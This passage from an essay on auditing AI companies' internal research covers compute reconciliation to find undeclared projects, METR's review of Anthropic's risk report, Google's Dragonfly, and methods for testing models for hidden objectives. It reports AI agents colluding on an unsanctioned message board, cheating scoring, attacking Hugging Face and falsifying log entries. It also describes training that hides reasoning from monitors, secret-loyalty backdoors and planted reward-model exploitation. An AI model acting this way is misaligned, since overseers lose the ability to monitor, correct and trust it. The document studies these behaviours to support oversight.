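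Spending is harder for a team to misrepresent, because finance and infrastructure staff keep most of the records, including those for compute. But the figures show how much a team used, not what it learned, and the size of a research group's staff is becoming a poor guide to its output. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, starts from METR's estimate that AI progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but had no part in that assessment. The post uses a simple model in which research labour and the compute for experiments matter equally:

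rate of discovery = √(labour × compute)

If compute stays the same, making discoveries *s* times as fast takes *s*² times the labour. Cotra estimates that better methods are arriving two to three times as fast, which would need four to nine times the labour. AI agents can supply that labour without any new hires. A reviewer who checked only the headcount would see no change in the group, and the agents' compute might appear in the accounts as office software.

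The reasoning project used 300,000 accelerator-hours. The example company uses 5 million a year to run models internally, and the shorter reasoning saves a fifth of that, or 1 million, so within four months the project saves more compute than it used. This supports the stated aim. But according to the records, 90,000 of the project's hours went to training runs that penalized the model whenever the monitor flagged its reasoning. Such training could teach a model to leave suspicious reasoning out of the text without changing what it does, so the reviewer has to consider whether somebody was trying to defeat the monitor.

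### Context, organisation and intent

A reviewer who doesn't know what competitors and the public already know may treat a textbook method as a dangerous secret, or believe a team that wrongly says everyone is doing the same thing. The reviewer can find out what is already known from published papers and from competitors' models and safety reports. The research group doesn't control these sources, but it often writes the summary that the reviewer reads. Published papers can also mislead the reviewer, because they may announce a result without the details needed to repeat it. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) describes researchers at AI companies who study other companies' papers and risk reports for practical help, and finds that these documents rarely contain enough detail to help them.

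To address the argument that competitors would build the same thing anyway, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) estimates both the risk that Anthropic's models add to the risk from other developers and the risk if every developer had similar models and practices.

Suppose two competitors have already published ways to shorten a model's reasoning. The example company's team had restricted its project to a need-to-know list to protect a commercial advantage, and that reason now looks weak. The restriction also kept out the staff who run the monitor, so the reviewer should ask for it to end. The competitors' papers don't help the monitor, however, so the handover stays blocked.

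A reviewer needs to know enough about the organisation to tell who made a decision and who benefits from it. The evidence is in approval records, minutes, reporting lines and bonus schemes, most of which executives control. A signature shows who approved a project but not who pushed for it, and an agreed conclusion can hide disagreement. In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from models that act against their developers' intentions. The rating is one word, but according to The Next Web, a review published with it revealed that senior people had argued on both sides. A reviewer who doesn't know how a decision was made may blame researchers for an executive's choice, or report the problem to the person who caused it.

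The head of products, whose bonus depends on running costs, approved the reasoning project. Nobody responsible for monitoring had a say. Whatever the project's merits, someone without a stake in the savings should make the decision again.

Intent is the hardest thing to establish. The best evidence is what people wrote before they knew the results and what they did when an unwelcome result came in. The team controls nearly all of this evidence and can keep awkward conversations out of the written record by holding them over the phone. People also describe their own motives generously, and a joke in a chat log can look like a confession. Intent matters less than the other kinds of knowledge for stopping harm, because a well-meant project can do just as much damage, but it matters for deciding what to do about the people involved. A reviewer who ignores it may punish an honest mistake or let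 a dishonest team try again after improving only its documentation.

In this case, according to a design note written before the first run, the team penalised flagged reasoning to reduce false alarms, and the monitor's logs show 1,500 false alarms a week. In the third week an engineer noticed that the monitor was missing more misbehaviour and told their manager, who removed the figure for missed misbehaviour from the report to the review panel. So the engineers made a mistake and reported it, but the manager hid a result from reviewers. The project can continue under a different manager, without the penalty, if the monitoring staff test each new version before anyone gives it more access.

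### What companies could disclose

Outside reviewers start with much less of this knowledge than inside reviewers. In April 2026, Charnock and colleagues proposed questions that developers should answer about the models they use for privileged internal work, such as AI research, producing training data and maintaining the systems that run models. The questions also cover models available to customers, since these can do sensitive work inside the company too.

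The questions fall into four groups:

- **Capabilities:** how the models score on tests of AI research, how they differ from public models, and what share of the compute for running models internally they take up.
- **Usage:** what the models do, how long they work without human direction, and what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews.
- **Safety mitigations:** which safeguards the company uses, whether it has tried to defeat them, and how the models score on tests for misbehaviour.
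- **Governance:** which uses the company forbids, who has access, how it responds to worrying behaviour, and how it updates its rules.

Answering every question would be burdensome, so Charnock and colleagues name four priorities: which behaviours the company monitors and how it plans to respond to them, how its internal models' capabilities differ from those of public models, what safeguards it has, and what proportion of training changes experts review. A company would report every 90 days, or sooner if its internal use of AI changed significantly.

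These answers would give an outside reviewer a good start on technical knowledge and some knowledge of projects, resources and organisation. The example company would have had to report that a model was about to start editing training code. The list has little on who gains from a decision and nothing on a team's motives, though a company's own statement about its motives would be weak evidence. Charnock and colleagues also acknowledge that pressure to publish could discourage companies from examining their own governance too closely. This is a real drawback, because a company that never examines a practice has nothing embarrassing to disclose about it.

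The public would see only a summary of the answers, and a summary can leave out a lot even when every word is defensible. In August 2026, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that the company might plausibly exceed two. Someone who read only the public sentence would have been more confident than the company was that the factor was below two.

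### METR's review of Anthropic's February report

METR's May 2026 review shows what a specialist can do with the details. METR examined one section of the February report, on the danger that AI could automate research and development and so speed up technology enough to upset the balance of power or escape human control. Anthropic had concluded that the risk of its models causing such a catastrophe was "very low". It argued that Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, was not close to fully automating research in important fields. Anthropic used AI research, the field it knew best, as an early indicator for the others.

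Anthropic's tests gave this conclusion less support than they had for earlier models. Opus 4.6 came close to the maximum on most tasks in one internal set of research problems. On another set it scored 0.613, just above 0.6, the score below which Anthropic could rule out that a model was equivalent to an entry-level researcher. Anthropic also tracked the pace of improvement and thought it fairly steady, but had low confidence in that estimate. The conclusion therefore depended mainly on a survey that asked 16 technical staff whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, with better software tools around it. Anthropic reported that none of them thought this more than 50% likely.

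METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that this evidence did not establish the conclusion. Many of the faults were in the survey. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so people who put the chance at 49% and at 0.1% had to tick the same box. Respondents could read in the questionnaire that Anthropic would use it to decide whether a higher risk level applied, and the table with the key question described the abilities as ones "that we don't expect to see".

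Five of the 16 had at first given a higher answer. Anthropic went back only to those five to clarify what they meant. METR saw no reason to think Anthropic had pressed them hard, but it had seen only summaries of the conversations. One of the five never directly gave a new answer, and Anthropic counted that person as thinking the threshold had not been met. In its original review, METR treated this as a significant fault. It dropped the criticism from an updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the wording.

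The survey was also small. Even if Anthropic had picked the 16 at random and all of them had given the reassuring answer at once, as many as 17% of its technical staff could have disagreed. (If 17% disagreed, a random sample of 16 would miss all of them about 5% of the time.)

A statistician who had never trained a model could have found all these faults by reading the questionnaire and the correspondence, neither of which was in the public report. METR found them because it had access to these documents and read them carefully. A company can arrange the same kind of review without hiring an AI researcher.

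Other faults could be spotted only with knowledge of the field. The most important was the step from "cannot fully automate research" to "low risk". AI research consists of choosing a direction, writing software, running experiments and analysing the results. METR pointed out that if AI did everything except choose the direction, progress could still speed up enormously. The doubling of pace at Anthropic that Cotra later analysed happened without full automation. A lay reviewer would probably have accepted that a model which can't replace a junior researcher can't transform research.

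METR also doubted that the staff could answer the question well. They had to guess how much each model would improve with better tools, and some of them had hardly used one of the models. METR knew from its own controlled trials of AI's effect on programmers' productivity that people judge such effects poorly. Finally, it wanted an argument for using AI research as an early indicator of danger in other fields. It thought AI research probably was such an indicator, but said that it lacked the expertise in weapons and cybersecurity to investigate. Reviewers with expertise in only one field, such as AI or biology, could therefore miss a danger in another.

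METR still agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had automated a dangerous field. If Anthropic had kept the model internal, there would have been no public reports whatever the model could do, and METR would have had to ask the company for much more information.

The review also took more than seven weeks for a five-page section. METR began on 6 March and sent Anthropic its finished versions on 27 April. By then Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview, which the review did not cover.

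### Whether it is too early to audit

In September 2026, Cotra raised a problem that a better survey would not have solved. Companies seldom make claims about the risk of losing control of AI that are precise enough for anyone to confirm or refute, and nobody has a settled way to measure that risk. Companies publish scores on tests of whether their models behave as intended, but training may only have taught the models to do well on the tests. Even a forecast for the next few months is unreliable, because AI that speeds up AI research could suddenly become far more capable. Cotra considers auditing and verification valuable, but thinks the current enthusiasm for them is premature.

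Cotra proposes that outside investigators work more like scientists, forming hypotheses about the risk, looking for ways to test them, and publishing as much of the evidence as they can. Companies could then copy each other's successful methods, and outside scientists, who gain less from fast progress, could help set standards. Readers could also tell a demanding evaluator from a friendly one. But companies control what evaluators may publish. An Effective Altruism Forum post, *total research transparency would be nice*, complains that evaluators such as METR must justify in advance all information they want to share.

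The reply to Cotra is that much of a reviewer's work doesn't depend on a science of AI risk. A reviewer can check whether a filter was running, how many people answered a question, or whether a team carried out the test it described. The miscounted answer in Anthropic's survey and the unfiltered contractor platforms were both errors that such checks could find. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues more broadly for auditing whole companies, including how they use models internally. It proposes four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit of a system to continuous checks that would hold up against deception.

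The reply is convincing about facts and conduct, such as false results and hidden projects, which count against a team under any standard. But it doesn't answer Cotra about the size of the risk. A company could run every test it promised and report every score honestly while the tests missed the danger. A reviewer should report on the team's conduct and the level of risk separately, and should be willing to write "unknown" for the level of risk. Otherwise a director who reads that the reviewer found no irregularities may well conclude that the research is safe.

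### Experts who are not independent

The people who could have found the technical faults in Anthropic's argument have mostly done similar research, or hope to. A former employee may own shares in the company or have friends on the team, and someone who wants a job there has a reason to be agreeable. Experts with no personal interest in the result can still share the team's blind spots. If everyone in a field judges models by the same tests, an expert from that field may not think to question those tests. A retired judge would have none of these problems, but might not see why shorter reasoning matters for monitoring.

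A mixed team is one remedy. An AI researcher can explain what an experiment might produce, an investigator can read the approval records, and a specialist in biology or security can cover what the AI researcher doesn't know. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks companies to admit several evaluation organisations with different expertise and to let them publish their disagreements. The main weakness of a mixed team is that when the discussion becomes technical, members tend to defer to whoever knows most. It helps if members write down their views before they meet.

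Another option is to give the decision to an independent person and pay technical advisers to answer that person's questions. The advisers' ties matter less, because they don't decide. But the person in charge has to know what to ask, and may not notice when an answer is too favourable. Putting the same question to two advisers from different backgrounds separately would expose some of this bias. The advisers' fees must not depend on their answers. The open letter sets the same condition for evaluation organisations, and adds that they should have no other significant business with the companies they evaluate.

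Cooling-off periods deal with past and future jobs. Under American law, an accounting firm may not audit a company whose chief executive or finance chief worked on that company's audit for the firm during the previous year. In AI, if experts have to wait before reviewing a former employer, their knowledge goes out of date. If progress has doubled in speed, a year away puts an expert as far behind as two years used to. A waiting period after the review, during which the reviewer may not take a job at the company, avoids this problem. It may put off good candidates, who would be giving up some of the best-paid jobs in the field, so whoever appoints the reviewers should expect to compensate them for the restriction.

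I would combine these remedies for most companies, but even together they don't settle how to use an expert whose conflict of interest nobody can remove.

Anthropic faced an extreme case of this in August, when it gave a version of its Claude Mythos 5 model access to internal messages, documents and code and asked it to check part of the draft risk report for omissions. According to The Next Web, the model's review took 24 minutes and began by stating that a Claude model was reviewing an assessment of Claude models. It described the draft as largely faithful, but found one part more reassuring than the full record supported. It also objected that Anthropic had removed all mention of an important incident when it could have given a less detailed account. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them with the report.

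Criticisms like these are useful even from a reviewer with a conflict of interest, because others can check them against the records. A judgment that the overall risk is low is much harder to check, so it should come from people who gain nothing by making it.

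## Finding projects that were never declared

Even independent experts can judge only the projects they are shown. To find the others, a reviewer can compare the project register with records kept outside the research group, and ask about anything the declared projects don't explain. Accountants call this reconciliation. Much of the thinking about how to do it for AI comes from arms control. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers how one state could check that another isn't secretly training a powerful model. A company has an easier job, because it can order its own staff to hand over the records.

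### Matching compute to projects

Compute is the best place to start looking for undeclared projects. High-end chips are specialised and take up a lot of space, as Baker and colleagues point out, whereas a dataset or an algorithm is easy to hide. Companies already meter their compute, and *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) says the main difficulty is sorting it by use. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) also distinguishes how much compute a customer used from what they used it for.

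The reviewer should get the total from the people who run the machines, and from the cloud provider's invoices if the company rents chips, because a team that is hiding a project will leave that project's hours out of its own figures. Before looking at any project, the reviewer can also check the total against the number of chips. The example company's 100 million accelerator-hours a year equal about 11,400 chips running day and night. If purchase records showed 14,000 chips, about 23 million hours would be missing from the total.

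If the infrastructure staff might be helping to hide a project, the reviewer needs a measurement those staff don't control, such as electricity use. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated a data centre whose operator claimed only to be running finished models. In these simulations, the method detected at least 96% of training runs when the operator made no attempt to hide them, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Against the most effective of eight hiding strategies, it detected at least 87% over a day. The method looks for training where there should be none, and research clusters train models all the time, so it would be most useful in data centres that are supposed to serve only customers.

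Next, the reviewer matches the hours to declared projects. Each job on a cluster usually carries a project code, so most of this is addition. But a code can be false, as it was when the six researchers charged their persuasion model to customer service. The reviewer therefore has to check whether the declared work really needed the hours. Baker and colleagues give a formula for this:

hours explained = declared operations ÷ (chip's peak operations per hour × utilisation)

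A chip's utilisation is the fraction of its peak speed that it achieves. Suppose the customer service project declares a training job of 2 × 10²³ operations, on chips with a peak speed of 4 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour and a usual utilisation of 50%. The job should take 100,000 chip-hours. If the records show that it used 300,000, the team has to account for the extra 200,000, which is the amount the persuasion model used.

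The team might have an innocent explanation. The declared job would have taken 300,000 hours at 17% utilisation, and Baker and colleagues report that utilisation can range from below 1% to around 90%. Chips also repeat some calculations to save memory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a run declared at 10²⁵ operations for which the chips performed 1.5 times as many. The reviewer can settle most such cases by asking for the model trained in those hours and rerunning a short part of the training to measure its speed.

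Most of the remaining hours, which match no project, will have ordinary explanations. People reserve chips and then barely use them. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (2026) found that half of all jobs on a university cluster of 319 chips used, on average, less than 5% of their chips' processing capacity. People also cancel jobs before they finish. *SAKURAONE* (2026), a study of a cluster used to develop language models, found that cancelled jobs took up 73.5% of the occupied chip time, while failed jobs took up only 0.3%. A reviewer still shouldn't dismiss cancelled jobs, because a job may have saved a usable model before somebody stopped it.

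On the SAKURAONE cluster, small jobs used their chips lightly for most of the time they held them, whereas the larger jobs that mainly continued a model's training kept their chips busy. The research group Epoch AI found that final training runs were a small share of research compute spending at all three companies it examined, and that other research tends to use chips less steadily. An AI company should therefore expect its unexplained chip time to come largely from experiments that somebody forgot to label.

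### What the unexplained hours could hide

Suppose the reviewer at the example company has explained 98% of the 100 million hours, leaving 2 million unexplained. To hide a training run of 20 million hours, a team would have to pass off at least 18 million of them as other work. That equals the entire compute budgets of 180 average projects, so somebody would very probably notice.

A 5,000-hour adjustment of an existing model, by contrast, is 0.25% of the remainder. The records would have to account for more than 99.995% of the company's compute to make the remainder smaller than this one job. Measurements are unlikely to be that accurate. An error of just 1% in the total is a million hours, or 200 times the size of the job.

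Breaking the remainder down by team and week is more useful. Two million hours a year is about 38,000 a week, or 1,900 a week for each of 20 teams if they all label their work equally badly. A team that ran the 5,000-hour job in a single week would have 6,900 unexplained hours instead of 1,900, which would give the reviewer a reason to call. But if the team spread the job over 20 weeks, it would add only 250 hours a week, which nobody would notice.

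With good records, reconciliation can rule out that the company has secretly trained a large new model on machines it knows about. It can't rule out that somebody has given an existing model a hidden loyalty or removed its safeguards, because either could take very little compute. It also can't rule out harmful use of an existing model, such as an executive asking it for help with a crime. The persuasion model took 200,000 hours, which would be a tenth of the remainder if the team had left it unlabelled. Because the team gave it a false label, the reviewer has already counted those hours as explained, and only the check on the customer service project would find it.

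### Checking other records

The company needs to compare the compute figures with other departments' records. Each set of records can reveal work that compute hours would not show, and each produces its own false alarms.

| Record | What it can reveal | Common innocent explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Data access | A team using data that its declared project doesn't need | Old permissions, debugging, shared accounts |
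| Code changes | Steady work on software that belongs to no declared project | Tidying up finished work, code that several projects share |
| Purchases | Rented chips, bought data or contractors outside the usual systems | Free trials, bulk orders, late paperwork |
| Staff assignments | People whose time no declared project accounts for | Leave, support work, a recent reorganisation |
| Interviews | Accounts that contradict each other or the records | Poor memory, a legitimate promise of secrecy |

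Data records are the most useful records for detecting small adjustments to a model. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) describes tests on models of three sizes that researchers had trained to be secretly loyal to someone. Auditors who could only question the finished models mostly failed to detect the loyalty, although they did better when they knew whom it served. Checks of the training data reliably identified the planted examples. A company's reviewer would need the training job's own record of which files it read, because a dishonest team could hand over a clean set.

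Purchases matter because the compute total covers only the machines somebody has counted. Baker and colleagues use a price of $2 per accelerator-hour in one of their estimates. At that price, renting enough chips for the persuasion model would cost $400,000, and the finance department should notice the invoice. The 5,000-hour job would cost $10,000, which a manager might be able to approve alone.

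Interviews work best when the reviewer knows whom to ask. The staff who manage the company's own cluster are likely to know about undeclared work on it, as are the researchers who do the work and the managers who ordered it. If the chips are somewhere else, procurement, finance and legal staff may know. Baker and colleagues think interviews could expose inconsistencies but call their effectiveness unclear, because it depends on how well people lie. The reviewer can separately ask several people factual questions, such as "Which projects did you work on in March, and who else was on them?" The answers are harder to rehearse than answers to "Is anything wrong?"

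Checking several records also makes a project harder to hide. If data logs, code history and staff assignments each had an independent 40% chance of exposing a project, the reviewer would find it about 78% of the time (1 − 0.6³). The chances are reasonably independent when six researchers are hiding the project from everyone else, but an executive who orders the secrecy can close all three records to the reviewer with one instruction.

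### Google's Dragonfly

In 2016 a few Google executives, including the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, began discussing a search engine for China that would censor results about subjects such as human rights and student protest. Engineers joined the project, code-named Dragonfly, in early 2017. According to The Intercept's *Google Shut Out Privacy and Security Teams From Secret China Project* (2018), only a few hundred of Google's 88,000 staff were on the need-to-know list. Managers told some of them that they could lose their jobs for discussing the project with anyone outside it. Leaders often took no written notes at high-level meetings, and the teams were forbidden to raise Dragonfly directly with Pichai or the company's founders. Sergey Brin, a founder who sat on the board of Google's parent company, later told staff that he had known nothing about the project until the press reported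 it.

Google did have reviewers on the project. Yonatan Zunger, a senior engineer, was responsible for its privacy review, and the privacy and security teams involved had six to eight members. They wanted to ask, among other things, whether users in China would control their own data. Zunger recalled the head of Google's China business replying, "I don't know if I want you asking those questions." The reviewers still wrote a report of more than a dozen pages, warning that Google would be expected to work as part of the Chinese state's surveillance system. They planned to present it to Pichai and other leaders at a meeting that was postponed several times. The meeting took place in late June 2017, but nobody told Zunger or the security team.

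This account comes from Zunger and three unnamed employees, and Google declined to answer questions about it. Zunger had objected to the project, which may have biased Zunger's memory of it, but the other three supported the account of how the China head treated the reviewers.

The public learned of Dragonfly through a leak in August 2018. The Intercept's *Google Struggles to Contain Employee Uproar Over China Censorship Plans* (2018) describes managers cutting off staff access to documents about the project as soon as the story appeared. Engineers on the project also hid their code, according to an employee's memo that The Intercept (2018) obtained. The employee had identified at least 215 people who seemed to be working on Dragonfly full-time, and code that dated back to May 2017. So for 15 months before the leak, a reviewer with access to code history and staff assignments could probably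 have found a project larger than many that Google acknowledged.

The data-access record would have mattered even more. Google owned a Chinese web directory, 265.com, and Dragonfly's engineers used searches made there to work out what to censor. Company procedure required the privacy staff to review such analysis, but they learned of this work from the press. They confronted the executives in charge, the engineers lost access to the data, and this "effectively ended" the work, according to two people cited in The Intercept's *Google’s Secret China Project “Effectively Ended” After Internal Confrontation* (2018). If the system had required the privacy team's approval before releasing the data, that confrontation could have happened much earlier.

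Detection alone would not have been enough, because the chief executive knew about Dragonfly and supported it. Zunger's team had put its main objections in writing more than a year before the leak, but it had no right to send the report straight to the board.

The end of Project Dragonfly shows how hard such records can be to interpret. Google told the engineers in December 2018 that they would move to other work, but some employees outside the project didn't believe it was over and checked the company's systems themselves. The Intercept (2019) reported that they found about 500 changes to Dragonfly's code in December, more than 400 in January and February, and about 100 people still assigned to its budget. Other sources said the engineers might just be finishing what they had started. Google said in March 2019 that no work was happening, and in July a Google vice-president told a Senate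 hearing that the company had terminated the project, according to Fortune's *Google Has Terminated Project Dragonfly, Its Censored Chinese Search Engine* (2019). An internal reviewer with the right to question the engineers could have found out within days what the changes were for.

### Work that no person ordered

Dragonfly had managers who knew its purpose. But when AI agents do the research, harmful work can begin without anyone ordering it, so there may be nobody to interview about why it began.

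In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It launched tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to work in isolation from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them had communicated through an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 later took part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had unintentionally given many of them impossible tasks, and they were looking for ways to cheat the scoring. Some agents assigned work to others, which passed parts of it on.

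Comparing compute use with approved allocations would have found nothing here, because the test was an approved project and the agents ran on the hours allotted to it. What they did with those hours was undeclared, so a reviewer would have had to compare the agents' actions with their instructions.

METR's investigation depended on a copy of the message board, from which the investigators recovered more than 70,000 messages and files, and on about 1,300 transcripts of what individual agents had done, including their written reasoning. By tracing messages to the agents that wrote and read them, the investigators could reconstruct which agents had started what.

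The investigators also used the message board to check whether OpenAI's transcripts were complete. OpenAI had at first supplied about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out that this set was incomplete, OpenAI provided a much broader one. The investigators then picked 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the agent behind each. They concluded that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Any reviewer who receives files from the group under review can do the same by sampling a record the group didn't select and checking whether the files account for the sample.

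In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified some entries, apparently as small experiments. METR found no case of an agent successfully rewriting its log afterwards but couldn't rule it out. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had far too much to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the records. Those agents made mistakes, including one that left a large amount of data out of a draft chart. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. OpenAI set the scope of the investigation, which excluded earlier incidents in training and the studied agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems.

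According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company had seen signs of trouble well before the attack on Hugging Face. In late May, an internal team observed cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using a message board. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to the test and to an improvised message board, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. After a second alert on 5 July, OpenAI took a compromised system offline, but the leaders responsible for responding to incidents did not realise what the communication between agents meant. Testing resumed on 7 July, and the attack ran from 11 to 13 July. Another alert followed on 19 July, and only on 20 July did OpenAI connect the attack with its own agents. The company says that, in hindsight, some of the early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

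People at OpenAI therefore knew of the message board at least two weeks before the attack. They had no rule that agents doing something nobody had asked for was reason enough to stop and tell someone senior. A company could write such a rule by requiring every agent to have a named person responsible for it, a stated task and a list of systems it may use. An agent started by another agent would inherit the same person and limits. Any work outside those limits would count as undeclared, even if the project had approval. To decide which cases to look at first, the reviewer could use the two scales in METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), one for how far an agent knowingly exceeded its instructions and one for what it did to avoid detection.

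The logs also need protection from the agents whose activity they record. METR argued in October 2026 that companies should treat monitoring tools as critical to security, because AI systems have begun to cover up evidence of misbehaviour. At a minimum, agents should not be able to edit or delete their own logs, and someone outside the research group should hold a copy.

### What the search costs

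Searching for hidden projects means monitoring employees, and the logs that could expose a secret project can also help managers find staff who object to one, including those who might otherwise report concerns. When the Dragonfly memo circulated at Google, human resources staff ordered employees to delete it, in emails that tracked whether they had been opened. The Intercept also described a Google team that hunted for leaks and, according to a former employee, monitored an employee joke board to gauge how staff felt about a military contract.

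A company can limit this by starting with each team's total machine hours, datasets and code changes, which reveal little about any one person. The reviewer needs names only when a team can't explain its figures. Reading private messages should require a specific suspicion and a second person's approval, and the company should log the reviewer's searches. Baker and colleagues suggest restricting verification to large-scale uses of compute, which would be far less intrusive. In a company, however, that would miss the 5,000-hour adjustments. I think small jobs that start from the most capable models are still worth checking, but most other small jobs are not.

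A central file that lists every restricted project with its staff, data and purpose could leak, and it would be very valuable to a competitor or a spy. Attackers also target outside reviewers. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and had later probed its systems, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive. It is safer to leave the detailed records where they are, let the reviewer search them there, and keep only code names and totals in the central file.

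Deleting records quickly would also reduce the damage from a leak. Baker and colleagues suggest that developers might store sensitive usage data for as little as a few days if nobody finds a discrepancy. But OpenAI traced the agents' message board back to May, more than two months before it understood what had happened. A company should probably keep logs of what agents did for at least a year, even if it deletes customers' conversations much sooner.

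Suppose the example company's 2 million unexplained hours consist of 400 jobs of 5,000 hours each. If each job takes two hours to look into, checking them all takes 800 hours, or less than half of one person's working year. But if one of those jobs is harmful, the other 399 inquiries go to people who at worst forgot a label. The damage to trust depends largely on how the reviewer asks. A first message that asks people to fill in the missing project code will do less harm than one from the legal department. Secrecy also damages trust. The Intercept knew of six people who had left Google between December 2018 and early March 2019, at least some of them partly because of Dragonfly and the way its leaders had handled it.

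## Testing finished models for hidden objectives

A search of the company's records may turn up a training job that nobody can explain, or one whose explanation the reviewer doubts. The job will usually have produced a model, which the reviewer can test without relying on the team's account of it. Testing is fairly easy when the reviewer knows what to look for. If the six researchers at the example company hand over their "customer service" model, the reviewer can have it discuss politics with volunteers and measure how many change their minds. A hidden objective, such as a secret loyalty, is much harder to find, because the model may behave normally in almost every conversation.

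### Questions, training data and internal activity

The most obvious method is to question the model in many situations and look for answers that change when they shouldn't. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated version, which changes the question and measures the effect. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 model misdescribed what a short program would do in 26 of 30 attempts. After an AI agent renamed two of the program's variables from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake once in 30 attempts. An investigation like this costs $1 or $2. A reviewer could use the same method to check whether a model's advice changes depending on which politician is named.

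The reviewer can also search the training data for examples that would teach a model to behave badly. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) describes an AI auditor that reads 100 to 200 of the 1,000 examples in a dataset and reports harmful patterns, including any that appear only alongside a particular name or topic. If ten of the 1,000 examples are harmful, a random sample of 150 has an 80% chance of including at least one. But if 1,000 examples in a million are harmful, a sample of the same size has only a 14% chance. For a large dataset, the reviewer needs software that can search all of it by meaning.

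The third method is to read the model's internal activity, the long lists of numbers it computes while processing text. A sparse autoencoder breaks these numbers down into "features", each of which tends to be active when the text concerns a particular subject. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic introduced a newer tool that turns the numbers into sentences. One copy of the model describes the activity, and another tries to reconstruct the numbers from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that make the reconstruction more accurate.

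These descriptions are easy to read but can be wrong. Some mention phrases that don't appear in the text the model was processing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for themes that recur across several descriptions and check those themes by other methods.

### The 2025 experiment at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) describes a blind test of all three methods. One group of researchers trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to pursue an objective that they kept secret from the auditors. The objective was to exploit faults in reward models, which are AI systems that score another model's answers during training. The researchers invented 52 faults, such as giving high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate. The trained model tried to exploit these faults and avoided admitting why. It also exploited faults that its training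 had not covered, which suggested that it had learned a general objective and not just a set of habits.

Four teams of researchers then investigated the model. Their access varied, and one team received no training data. After a period of open investigation, the organisers told the teams about one of the model's odd behaviours. Each team had to explain what caused that behaviour and list the other behaviours with the same cause.

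Three of the four teams gave the correct answer, all except the one without access to the training data. The best team found the crucial training data after 90 minutes of work by one researcher.

Questioning the model produced many clues. It put chocolate in a sushi recipe and rated itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy. When auditors wrote the beginning of an answer for it to continue, it sometimes revealed that it was deliberately avoiding mention of reward models. But the successful teams' breakthrough came from finding a small set of training documents that described the faults. They could then read the full list of faults or ask the model for it.

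The best team found the documents with a sparse autoencoder. Anthropic later found that an ordinary search of the training data by meaning worked just as well with the same prompt, so the result is weaker evidence than it first seemed that autoencoders can extract knowledge a model does not reveal. The autoencoder did have an advantage when the starting point was a chocolate omelette recipe. A search from the recipe would find only more recipes, but the autoencoder showed that features about reward model faults were active while the model wrote the recipe.

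The fourth team's failure suggests that a reviewer needs the training data, but it is weak evidence by itself. Even if the data made no difference, there was a one-in-four chance that the only team to fail would be the one without it. The teams may also have differed in skill. Anthropic warns against drawing strong conclusions from the ranking and points out that there may be no small set of documents that explains what is wrong with a real model.

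### Automated auditors

People can play this game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but AI agents can start afresh each time, so researchers can measure how often a method works. In July 2025 Anthropic reported results for three such agents in *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*. The first investigated the same model as the four human teams, using chat, data analysis and tools for reading the model's internal activity. It found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts, and often failed because it stuck to an early guess. Running many copies and pooling their findings raised this to 42%. The agent may do worse on other models, because the researchers had also used this model to develop it.

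The second agent wrote tests for a behaviour that a researcher had named, and 88% of its attempts distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. The gap between 13% and 88% shows how much it helps to know what to look for. The third agent held hundreds of conversations with each model and found seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person had to review the many suspicious transcripts it produced.

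Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a later study of the same model, gives better evidence about the role of training data. Agents without the data found the hidden objective less than 3% of the time with other tools, and 12% to 15% of the time when they could read descriptions of the model's internal activity. Such descriptions therefore help a reviewer who can't get the data, but most attempts still fail.

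Having all the training data can also distract an auditor. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that agents did worse with the data from every stage of training than with only the data from the first stage, which contained the crucial documents. When the agents had all the data, they tended to search the later stages and miss those documents.

All these results concern one model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested auditors on 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. After each investigation it could make ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them was right.

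| What the agent could use besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Changes to internal activity meant to make the model more honest | 22.3% |
| Transcripts from a separate auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Beginning the model's answers for it | 51.6% |
| Having the model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Having the model continue plain text | 58.0% |

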